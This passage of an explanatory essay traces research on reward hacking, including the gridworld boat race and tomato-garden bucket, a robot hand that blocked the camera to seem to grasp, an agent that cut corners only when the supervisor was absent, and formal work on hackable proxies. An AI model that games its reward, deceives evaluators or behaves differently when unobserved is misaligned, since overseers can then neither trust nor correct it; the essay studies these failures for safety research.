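For totals of 2 and 1, this comes to 73 percent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the person's answers as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that a few careless answers wouldn't distort the model too much. To save labor, they usually trained three reward models and asked about the clips on which the three disagreed most. In the Atari games, they covered the on-screen score with a black box because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it.

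People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, though its results on Atari games were more mixed. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray wrote in OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), that they had spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

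The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be holding it. The people who judged the clips couldn't tell from a flat picture how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

According to the post, agents can adopt policies that "trick the evaluators", but the robot didn't need any idea of an evaluator to do this. Training reinforced whatever behavior led to preferred clips, and blocking the view was presumably easier than controlling a grip. The hand is a single illustrated example. The post doesn't give the number of runs that ended this way, and the hand doesn't appear in the longer paper.

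The paper describes what happened when the reward model got all its feedback at the start of training. In these tests, a program with access to the true reward chose the better clip in place of a person. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and it got no corrections as the agent improved.

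A 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues shows the effect more directly. They took a fully trained reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed, as Leike and colleagues recount in their 2018 paper on reward modeling.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. This is like Krčah and Ofria's routine of watching the latest winner and correcting the measure, except that the correction is continuous and the person doesn't have to write a new formula. But people can correct only what they can see. The contractors who compared clips were told to judge only events they had witnessed, which is sensible but leaves an agent free to improve its appearance instead of its performance.

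### A score the agent never sees

The boat and robot hand failures were both accidents that somebody noticed. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) set out to make such failures repeatable. They published the code for a set of simple environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent occupies one cell and can move up, down, left or right, and each attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

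Several of the eight authors had done formal work on wireheading. Laurent Orseau had invented the delusion box with Mark Ring, and he, Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg had worked on the theory of corrupted rewards earlier that year. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg had helped develop the method of training on human preferences.

In each environment, the agent learns from a visible reward function R, but the researchers judge it by a *performance function* R*, which measures what they want and which the agent never receives. A computer can measure the difference between the two scores, whereas earlier researchers had to watch their creatures to find out that a high score was misleading.

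The gridworlds paper calls a task a *robustness* problem if R and R* are the same, and a *specification* problem if they differ. An agent has a reason to become more robust, since it would earn more reward, but a faulty reward function gives it no reason to correct the fault. Leike and colleagues argued that specification problems should therefore probably have a higher priority in safety research.

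The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms in each environment. A2C adjusts a policy directly, much as REINFORCE does, while Rainbow learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Neither plans ahead with a model of the world. The researchers trained each algorithm for a million steps, repeated this with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. If "worst" meant lowest in visible reward, discarding those runs could slightly exaggerate how reliably the algorithms found the loopholes.

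### The boat race

The first of the two environments for reward gaming is a miniature version of CoastRunners. A boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a closed track. Some tiles have arrows, and the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters one in the arrow's direction. The hidden performance function counts clockwise motion minus counterclockwise motion.

Suppose the track has eight tiles and every second one has an arrow. A full lap takes eight moves and earns 12 points. But the boat can instead enter one arrow tile, back out, and enter it again. Each round trip takes two moves and earns 3 points, so eight moves again earn 12. Over 100 steps both methods earn 150 points, but only the first completes any laps, twelve and a half in total. The environments also deduct 1 point per step by default, which lowers both totals by the same amount.

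Both algorithms learned to go back and forth instead of racing. In one respect this result is weaker than the original, because the CoastRunners agent scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the course. Leike and colleagues describe the two methods here as earning equal reward, so the agents had no incentive to choose one over the other. They probably settled on the shorter loop because a learner moving at random will find a two-move pattern long before an eight-move one.

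The gridworlds paper connects the problem to the theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, since the points for arrows aren't based on a potential. This is why the boat can collect points by going back and forth. A potential based on the boat's position wouldn't repair the game, because a lap also ends on the tile where it began and so would earn nothing. A better repair would be to deduct 3 points whenever the boat backs off an arrow, so that going back and forth earns nothing in total and a lap still earns 12.

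### The tomato garden

In the second environment, an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles. A watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. At every step the agent earns reward for each plant that *looks* watered, while the performance function counts the plants that really are.

One cell contains a bucket. When the agent walks into it, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered, though none has changed. An agent that actually waters the plants will usually have a few dry ones, because they dry out at random. An agent in the bucket cell earns the maximum reward at every step. If it stayed there for a whole attempt of 100 steps, each plant that started wet would have only about a 5 percent chance of being wet at the end.

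Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. Unlike the boat's trick, using the bucket earns more reward than doing the task as intended, so an agent should prefer it more strongly as it gets better at maximizing reward.

Leike and colleagues identified this as Ring and Orseau's delusion box problem. The bucket is a much simpler device, because it applies one fixed change to what the agent observes, while the original box could run any program the agent wrote for it. Ring and Orseau's agents already believed that the box existed and worked out that using it would benefit them, whereas A2C and Rainbow had to enter the bucket by chance before they learned to return because reward had followed. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary learner can end up deluding itself for a simpler reason, but it doesn't confirm the theory's account of why an ideal agent would.

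One objection is that the test is unfair, because the agent cannot know that the bucket isn't, say, a switch for a sprinkler system that waters all the plants. Leike and colleagues accepted this, and said the algorithms' failure was to be expected because they weren't designed to handle a misleading reward. They wanted the environments to encourage new kinds of agents that would infer what the designer meant, for example by asking a person or finding information about the bucket elsewhere. They also warned against training an agent on the hidden performance function, since that would solve these grids without solving the general problem.

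In another of the grids, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile, which loses it 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is absent. The supervisor is present in half of the attempts, and the agent can see whether it is. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Ofria's organisms did something similar when they stopped replicating in his test environment, but that account is a recollection, whereas anyone can rerun the gridworld experiment.

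These experiments mainly added repeatability and a numerical measure of the failure. They didn't reveal a new kind of exploit, and they can't show how often loopholes occur in ordinary tasks, because the designers put the loopholes there. Amodei and colleagues had asked for worlds in which something like a delusion box would arise naturally. The bucket in the garden doesn't meet that request, because it was placed there deliberately, following a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord. Leike and colleagues offered the grids as a minimal check, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. They also said that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

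### Four ways for a measure to fail

The gridworlds paper listed the boat and the bucket together as reward gaming, although the two exploits work differently. In March 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offered a finer classification that applied to economics and public policy as well as AI. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed its four categories earlier, and David Manheim helped him write them up in more detail, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

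They considered a person who wants to achieve a goal but can act only on a measure of it. In each category, a different mechanism breaks the connection between the goal and the measure.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing good luck | The top student in one exam usually does a little worse in the next |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design limit |
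| Causal | The person changes the measure without changing the goal | A teacher raises students' grades, but they have learned nothing more |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals exploits the measure | People supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The regressional variant is the simplest. Suppose a measure equals the goal plus random error, and the goal and the error vary equally. Candidates that score 10 points above average on the measure will then average only 5 points above the mean on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this shortfall. But it does limited harm, because if the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate with the highest score is still the one expected to do best on the goal.

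The extremal variant can be much worse. Sims's falling creatures are an example, since speed is a reasonable sign of walking for most bodies with legs, but not for a tall pole toppling over.

Later work clarifies when optimizing a measure does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends critically on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Harm is more likely if such gaps are relatively common. A bug that adds a million points to a score that normally runs from 0 to 100 is an extreme example of such a gap. Even if only one candidate in a thousand triggers the bug, a search that finds the highest score will find that candidate.

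A reinforcement-learning agent falls mostly under the adversarial variant. Its designer gives it an incentive to raise a measure, as the officials did with the bounty, and the agent raises it in a way the designer didn't expect. The variant requires only that the agent's goals differ from the designer's, not that the agent be hostile. The agent can also use the other mechanisms, for example by seeking out extreme conditions or changing the measure directly, as the teacher did with the grades.

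The classification is therefore of limited help to a designer who has to repair a reward function, because it would count both exploiting a rule and falsifying the records as adversarial. The cobra breeders delivered real dead snakes, and a better rule might have stopped them. A better rule would have made no difference if they had instead forged entries in the bounty office's accounts.

### Where tampering can enter

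In November 2018 Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering, the distinction that the cleaning robot illustrated. This division did depend on the repair. They cited the gridworlds paper for reward gaming and a June report by Everitt and Hutter for reward tampering.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed training agents with reward models like the one in the human-preferences experiments, and it listed the parts of such a system that an agent could tamper with. The first is the *feedback* that trains the reward model, which an agent could influence by, for example, coercing the people who give it. The second is the *observations* from which the model calculates the current reward, which the delusion box alters. The third is the *code* that implements the model. The last is the *stored value* of the reward in the computer's memory,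 like the win counter that Omohundro's chess machine could have overwritten.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, writes the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is the reward function's settings. An agent that games the reward looks for a state S that the function overrates, while an agent that tampers changes Θ or feeds the function a false version of S. In the survey's example, the settings are tiles in a gridworld, and the agent can switch one between −1 and +1 by standing on it. The survey calls this kind of interference with the reward function "wireheading", a narrower use of the word than usual.

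Leike and colleagues were more worried about gaming. They called it possibly the greatest weakness of their plan, because a reward model is a neural network and an agent might learn to produce inputs that fool it. For tampering, they cited the same Super Mario World recording as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and described existing examples as "somewhat contrived". They thought good software design might prevent the problem in practice. But Eurisko's rule H59 and the GenProg candidate that deleted its answer files weren't contrived. Both arose by accident in systems that researchers were trying to use, although better software design would have stopped them.

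The distinction between gaming and tampering is enough to identify the right fix in easy cases. The boat in the gridworld needs a better rule, and securing the computer that adds up its points would not help. The chess machine's counter needs protection from tampering, which a better rule would not provide.

The tomato garden is harder to classify as gaming or tampering. In 2017 the gridworlds paper called the bucket "a slightly different form of reward gaming". A year later, the reward-modeling paper listed interference with observations under tampering and cited Ring and Orseau's delusion box as the source. The classification changed even though Leike, Martic, Everitt and Legg co-wrote both papers.

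Either answer is defensible, as with the cleaning robot's rug. A rule that gave no points in the bucket cell would fix the problem in this garden, and so would putting the bucket out of reach.

The robot hand raises the same difficulty with real evaluators. It looks like gaming because the camera and the reward model worked as designed, and people gave high ratings to the wrong behavior. But the robot got those ratings by blocking the view, which interfered with the observations and, through them, the feedback. OpenAI's white lines helped people judge more accurately, which is the remedy for gaming. The remedy for tampering is to protect the observations, and a second camera that the hand couldn't block would probably have worked just as well.

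## The anecdote collections of 2018 and their value as evidence

Until 2018, anyone who wanted real examples of reward hacking had to search conference papers and blog posts or rely on other people's memories. Three collections then appeared between February 14 and April 2 of that year. A fourth, older collection grew out of an attempt to find the source of a famous story about tanks. Safety researchers have cited these collections ever since as evidence that misspecified objectives are a serious problem, so it matters how the compilers chose the stories and how well they checked them.

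### Who collected what

The writer Gwern Branwen made the oldest of the four collections. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he investigated a story about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. His *‘NN’ directory* dates the page to 2011, and a Hacker News thread of the same title drew 61 comments in October 2017. Branwen concluded that the story was probably false and that people should cite real failures instead, and he listed some.

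Branwen's list covers a wide range of cases, but the quality of its sources varies. It includes Thompson's paper on the tone circuit and Lenat's on Eurisko, along with a program that planned supplies for a Mars mission and supposedly made them last the most days by killing two thirds of the crew. Branwen's only source for the Mars story is a username. His source for a genetic algorithm that worked out the labels of images from where they were stored on a hard drive is a comment on a discussion site. He has kept adding to the list, so the current version includes cases from after 2018. In one, an agent playing Pokémon lost points for losing battles, so after a defeat it did not press the button to continue, much as Murphy's program had paused Tetris.

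In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Alex Irpan (2018) collected examples to show newcomers how often reinforcement learning fails. Faulty rewards were only one of the difficulties he described. He worked in the field himself and took most of his examples from recent papers by Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, because he saw that work most often.

One of Irpan's examples came from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, who trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. For the first part of the task, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm sometimes learned to tip the brick over instead of lifting it. Krčah had made nearly the same mistake with his jumping creatures. In another of Irpan's examples, researchers at Salesforce trained a program to summarize news articles by maximizing ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries.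 It got the highest score of their models by writing text that broke off into fragments such as "In. . . And.", so they used a different model.

Irpan had heard three more stories from other researchers. In one, a simulated robot hand was supposed to hammer in a nail, and its reward depended on how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan admitted that these accounts were secondhand and that he hadn't seen videos of them, but he found them plausible because reinforcement learning had gone wrong for him too often.

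In March 2018, Lehman and colleagues released the largest of the four collections up to then. The idea came from a suggestion that Elizabeth Ostrowski had made more than a decade earlier in a laboratory at Michigan State University. The team asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life, and received more than 90 submissions. The first version of the paper contained 27 anecdotes, described by the people who had run the experiments. The journal *Artificial Life* published the paper in 2020.

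Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four categories. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter meant, as with Sims's falling creatures. In the second, evolution exploited a bug, as in Feldt's overflow story. The third contains solutions that exceeded expectations, such as Thompson's circuit, and the fourth, unplanned resemblances to living things.

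Victoria Krakovna, who had helped write the gridworlds paper, published her list on April 2. She drew on Branwen, Irpan, Lehman and colleagues, and a list by Catherine Olsson, and put the cases into a spreadsheet with a form through which anybody could submit more. The list began with 30 examples, and readers later contributed another 20. She estimated that it had taken her about ten hours, since other people had done most of the finding and summarizing. She mainly decided which cases belonged, and included behavior that was clearly a hack but not solutions that were merely poor or surprising.

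| Collection | Where the cases came from | What its maker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen's page | Papers, posts and comments | Wrong rewards and unexpectedly bad proxies |
| Irpan's essay | Recent papers and talks with colleagues | Failures of deep reinforcement learning |
| Lehman and colleagues | First-hand accounts by experimenters | Surprises of any kind, including welcome ones |
| Krakovna's list | The other three, Olsson's list and public submissions | Clear hacks only |

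The four collections overlap, so they are not independent evidence, and an anecdote that appears in several of them should be counted only once. The boat race, the Lego bricks and Thompson's circuit appear both on Branwen's page and in Irpan's essay, and Krakovna's list is built from the other collections.

### Which stories reached safety researchers

Krakovna's rule fits the first two of Lehman and colleagues' categories and excludes most of the other two. Lehman and colleagues identified the misspecified fitness functions as the part that connected with AI safety, but their main purpose was to persuade biologists that digital evolution is inventive enough to teach them something about nature.

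The safety lists left out anecdotes like those in the fourth category. In 1990 Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of small programs that copied themselves, and expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, parasites evolved. They had lost their own copying code and ran their neighbors' code instead, so they were shorter and took less processor time to copy. Other programs then evolved to divert processor time from the parasites. Ray had hoped for something like this, so it wouldn't count as a hack. One of Krčah's creatures, a swimmer, had a tiny fin with no apparent use. The fin was the remnant of a large block that had got in the way, and it remained because mutation in his system could shrink a body part but never remove it.

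Someone who knows the paper only through safety writing will therefore think that evolution's surprises are mostly cheating, although the paper also includes welcome surprises by design. Safety writing does occasionally use anecdotes that don't involve cheating. Irpan, for example, used Thompson's circuit to illustrate the danger that an agent gets its reward for the wrong reasons, although the circuit did the task Thompson had set.

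### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each set. The network classifies the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Somebody then notices that all the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one.

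Branwen gathered versions of the tank story told over about 25 years, and they differ in nearly every detail. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network has learned to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, during a demonstration for officers, or when robot tanks start shooting at everything on a hazy day. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. None of the tellers cites a report of the original experiment.

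Contributors to a LessWrong thread, *machine learning and unintended consequences*, also traced the tank story as far back as a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, found a set of tank images that might have been the source, then ruled it out because the 1992 article was older. The Dreyfuses call the story a "legend" in the article. Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book that year, in almost the same words but without the word "legend".

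The story has some documented history. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a simple layered network to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the network had worked well enough for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. A related 1962 report describes processing the pictures to remove differences in overall brightness, so the network probably couldn't have relied on the weather.

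The other piece is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent in 2013. He wrote that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He commented at the talk that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen suggests that people repeated this objection until they came to treat it as a finding, and that Kanal couldn't correct them because his results were secret.

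This reconstruction is plausible but has gaps. Fredkin didn't name the speaker, so the link to Kanal is a guess. Branwen infers that nobody ever confirmed the objection partly from Fredkin's silence about it. Still, there is almost no evidence that something went wrong with a real tank detector, even though the story had been circulating in lectures and textbooks for decades. The weather in the story also changed as it spread, from sun in Fredkin's and the Dreyfus brothers' versions to clouds in many later ones.

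Failures like the one in the tank story do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who knew the story, trained a program to recognize 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The program did surprisingly well until he checked which parts of the pictures it was using and found that it was relying on the bubbles. His account is much better evidence than the tank story because he was reporting his own mistake and gave enough detail for others to see how it happened.

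### How accounts improve in the telling

A story about a real experiment can also change as people retell it. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could spot a bad classifier when shown an explanation of its decisions. By the following year, a blogger was describing it as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing.

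Several cases in the collections have also changed in retelling. Irpan wrote that the racing boat earned its points by collecting powerups that help a player finish faster, whereas OpenAI's account had it hitting targets along the route. People usually credit the vibrating soccer robot to Ng, Harada and Russell, but according to Branwen they were relaying an experiment by David Andre and Astro Teller. These slips don't affect the lesson, but they show that even a careful writer with easy access to the source will alter details, and the alterations tend to make a story neater. People drop the "perhaps", state a suspected cause as fact, and leave out the runs that went well.

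Lehman and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the people who had been there, but they couldn't remove it, because an experimenter who has told a funny story at conferences for 15 years is also a reteller. Feldt's story of the overflow and Ofria's of the hiding organisms are recollections of this sort. In June 2018, Irpan added a note to his essay asking readers who wanted to use one of his examples to cite the paper it came from, but there was no paper to cite for the room, the table or the hammer.

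Even so, the collections improved on what people had before. One reader told Krakovna that he used to make up an example of specification gaming whenever he had to explain AI risk. He was confident the example was representative but couldn't say it had happened, which often weakened his point.

### What a list can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The collections contain many, from very different methods. Branwen's list begins with linear programming, a technique for finding the best value of a formula within fixed limits. Economists used it in the 1940s to find the cheapest nutritious diet, but the result was not necessarily something anybody would want to eat. The list also includes agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Some of them choose plans that pass through the parts the model gets most wrong, where an object can move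 without anything touching it. Evolution, reinforcement learning and linear programming have little in common except that each searches for a high score. If all of them produce this kind of failure, the cause is more likely to lie in the score than in any one search method.

The lists can't show how often specification gaming happens because they don't include the total number of projects, and people don't submit anecdotes about reward functions that worked. Suppose collectors hear about one hack in ten. They would expect to gather 30 hacks from 1,000 projects if 30 percent of the projects had one, and the same number from 100,000 projects if only 0.3 percent did.

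Lehman and colleagues concluded that the number and variety of their stories suggest that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". This may be true, but because they asked for surprises, their collection could not have shown that surprises were rare. They also argue that many more stories must have been lost as researchers retired. This is reasonable, but accounts of uneventful experiments must have been lost too, and we can't know in what proportion.

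Irpan, who saw plenty of failures, had the opposite impression and wrote that "Reward hacking is the exception". In his experience, an agent that behaved absurdly had usually got stuck on a poor strategy when a better one would have earned it more reward. In his example, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for speed ended up on its back in one run and learned to shuffle along that way. Running upright would have been faster, so the reward didn't cause the failure.

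These can be hard to tell apart when all we have is a story. Irpan heard about an agent that was supposed to navigate a room and learned to walk out of bounds as fast as it could, which ended the attempt. Suppose it lost 1 point per step and earned 50 for reaching the target. A skilled agent that reached the target in 20 steps would score 30. A beginner that wandered for 100 steps without finding it would score −100, while leaving after 3 steps would score −3. Leaving would then be a beginner's mistake, and a better learner would stop doing it. But if the target were worth only 10 points, the skilled agent would score −10. Leaving would then be the best strategy, and a better learner would find it sooner.

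Branwen considered errors in the reward more troubling than biased photographs for this reason, and because more data will not correct them. He also pointed out that researchers had measured the damage from biased data. In 2011 Torralba and Efros took a program trained to recognize cars in one set of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57 percent to 36 percent, a large drop, but well short of the total failure in the tank story. The collections contain no comparable measurement for reward hacking.

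Irpan's ranking also depends on the methods available in 2018. Two years later, Chen Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had since tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, and that some newer methods were better at escaping poor strategies. Suppose 100 failures consist of 90 stuck agents and 10 hacks. If better methods fix 60 of the stuck agents, hacks rise from a tenth of the failures to a quarter, even though designers make as many mistakes as before.

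Reward hacking could be rare in experiments and still be familiar to almost everyone who runs them. Lehman (2019) wrote in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that nearly all practitioners of evolutionary computation had seen an intuitive fitness function produce undesirable behavior. If a researcher runs 200 experiments in a career and each has a 1 percent chance of being hacked, the researcher has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one hack.

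The lists have fewer examples of reward tampering. Krakovna later wrote that she knew of no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, and thought this was probably because the agents of the time could take too few actions. She did count it as tampering when an agent found a bug in the video game Q*bert that made the platforms blink and gave the agent an enormous number of points. Eurisko's credit-stealing rule, which was on Branwen's list, is a better candidate than she allowed for, though a rule that edits its own rating falls short of controlling the whole channel.

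### Obvious afterwards

Many people who read one of these stories think they would have foreseen the problem. OpenAI's post about the boat at first annoyed Irpan because he thought its point was "blindingly obvious". He changed his mind when he had to illustrate the same point himself and found the boat was the most compelling video available.

A reader of an anecdote sees the fitness function and its exploit together, so the exploit is much easier to recognize than it was for the designer. Branwen attributed designers' failure to foresee exploits to common sense. People know so well that a robot should lift a brick and not flip it that flipping never occurs to them, while an optimizer has no such knowledge to rule it out. Krakovna found that people shown a single example tended to tell her how to close that loophole, but that after seeing 50 they found it harder to believe a designer would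 have thought of them all.

The list of 50 loopholes is a fair caution against overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The loopholes came from 50 different designers, each of whom missed at least one. The list omits any loopholes that someone foresaw and closed before the first run, as Sims may have done with his swimming score. A better test would ask experienced designers to predict the exploits in untried reward functions. Lehman and colleagues reported that experienced researchers do develop better intuitions but still sometimes get comical results from a new simulation.

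### Whether trial and repair is enough

A skeptic can accept every story in the collections and still not be worried, reasoning that these are bugs and that engineers find and fix bugs. The record gives this view considerable support. Salesforce's researchers read their summaries and chose another model, and Sims corrected his walking trial. In nearly all of the cases, only some computing and an experimenter's time were lost.

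Joel Lehman, the first author of the 2018 collection, described the same routine that Krčah and Ofria had followed in a 2019 chapter written at Uber's AI laboratory. Researchers patch an exploit, and the patch may lead to another. The hand that threw its hammer is an example, if the story is accurate. Lehman thought this process usually worked but hid the problem, because researchers regard such episodes as their own mistakes and leave them out of their papers.

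He was less reassured by the lack of harm. Simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics tend to contain only a robot, some walls, and whatever the task requires, such as a light switch, so there is nothing valuable to break and nobody to hurt. The absence of damage in the collections is therefore largely a result of where the experiments took place, and is weak evidence about what the same behavior would do in an office. The anecdotes come from first versions of fitness functions, and a robot that evolves among people needs a first version that does no harm.

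Wide use creates a similar difficulty for systems that aren't robots. One of Lehman's examples is an evolved formula for deciding who gets a loan, which may score well on accuracy by using traits that the law forbids lenders to consider. Suppose a lender uses such a formula on 10,000 applications a day and needs a year to learn whether the loans were good. It will have made 3.65 million decisions before it can check the first ones. Wrongful refusals will never show up as errors, because those applicants had no loan to repay. Trial and repair still works in a sense, but the errors harm applicants before the lender can fix them.

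Bostrom's malignant failures are the extreme case, because nobody would be left to repair the system. The collections provide almost no evidence for or against his argument, because none of the systems in them could resist repair. Even Ofria's organisms couldn't stop him from writing another filter.

The anecdotes support one step of the threat models, the claim that designers write objectives with exploits they don't foresee. They don't show whether testing will catch those exploits before release, or how bad the consequences are when it doesn't, because both depend on facts about the later systems. A company can release a product in stages and watch what it does, and a defender of trial and repair would expect it to. Lehman proposed having people judge candidates during evolution. He conceded that the work is tedious, and that a robot evolved to win approval at a quick glance might sweep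 its mess under a rug.

### What machine-learning researchers thought

Surveys of researchers are one place to look for evidence that the collections changed minds. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. It gives some of them a summary of Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It then asks whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is.

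In the 2016 survey of 352 respondents, two thirds thought the problem was at least moderately important, but only a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. The survey preceded the 2018 collections, and most people had not yet heard of the boat.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all the questions word for word and surveyed authors from the same two conferences, so the comparison with 2016 is fairly sound. The share of respondents who placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field rose from 5 percent to about 20 percent. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), that share fell to 13 percent, and another 41 percent called the problem very important. In the same survey, 57 percent considered it harder than other problems in AI,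 but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes questions about the pace and effects of AI but gives no figure for Russell's argument, so the trend is clear only through 2023.

There is no good way to tell how much the lists contributed to the rise between 2016 and 2022. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument, not a collection of anecdotes, and AI Impacts didn't ask where they had come across the problem before. In those six years researchers also saw *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a great deal of press coverage, and language models that could write usable prose. Many of the 2022 respondents would have been students in 2016, so some of the change may reflect who was answering. The top rating fell between 2022 and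 2023, even though all the collections were still online and Krakovna's and Branwen's had grown. To measure the lists' effect, AI Impacts would have had to show one to a random half of its respondents before asking the question.

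## Reward hacking in larger systems, 2019 to 2026

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Researchers have since run a few tests that come close to varying only the agent's ability, and the results mostly support the prediction. A stronger agent sometimes finds an exploit that a weaker one misses, but it can also drop an exploit because it has learned to do better by performing the task as intended.

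### Which proxies can go wrong

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. (The paper also appeared with "Gaming" in its title instead of "Hacking".) They compare a proxy reward with the true one. If J(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect, the pair of rewards is *hackable* when there are two policies π and π′ with

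J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form an *unhackable* pair if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy reward omits part of what the owner values.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy that omits the kitchen | Proxy that counts only the attic |
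|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it scores the first row higher, although the owner prefers the second. The proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable because any choice it scores higher includes at least one more of the rooms it counts, and the kitchen alone can't outweigh that.

The proxy that omits the kitchen is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, it averages 0.6 points a day on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans the attic on five days out of ten and the kitchen every day, it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward. The worse policy therefore scores higher on the proxy.

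Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If an agent may use any random mixture of actions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when they rank all policies the same way, or when one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help. Adding the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell to a reward keeps the ranking of policies the same.

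The definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if switching between any two policies would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if no training run would ever make that switch. Nearly every reward in practical use is therefore hackable, including many that work well. The theorem doesn't involve the agent's ability, but it suggests why ability could matter. With a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true rewards always exist, and an agent that can reach more kinds of behavior has more chances to find a harmful switch.

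Skalse and colleagues also called the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". A reward function could forbid all tampering if the description of the world it uses included the effects of tampering. This helps explain why the bucket in the tomato garden was hard to classify.

### The same faulty rewards with stronger agents

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested the 2016 prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and then measured the true reward. They varied the agents' ability mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation.

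The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, which the paper calls a *phase transition*.

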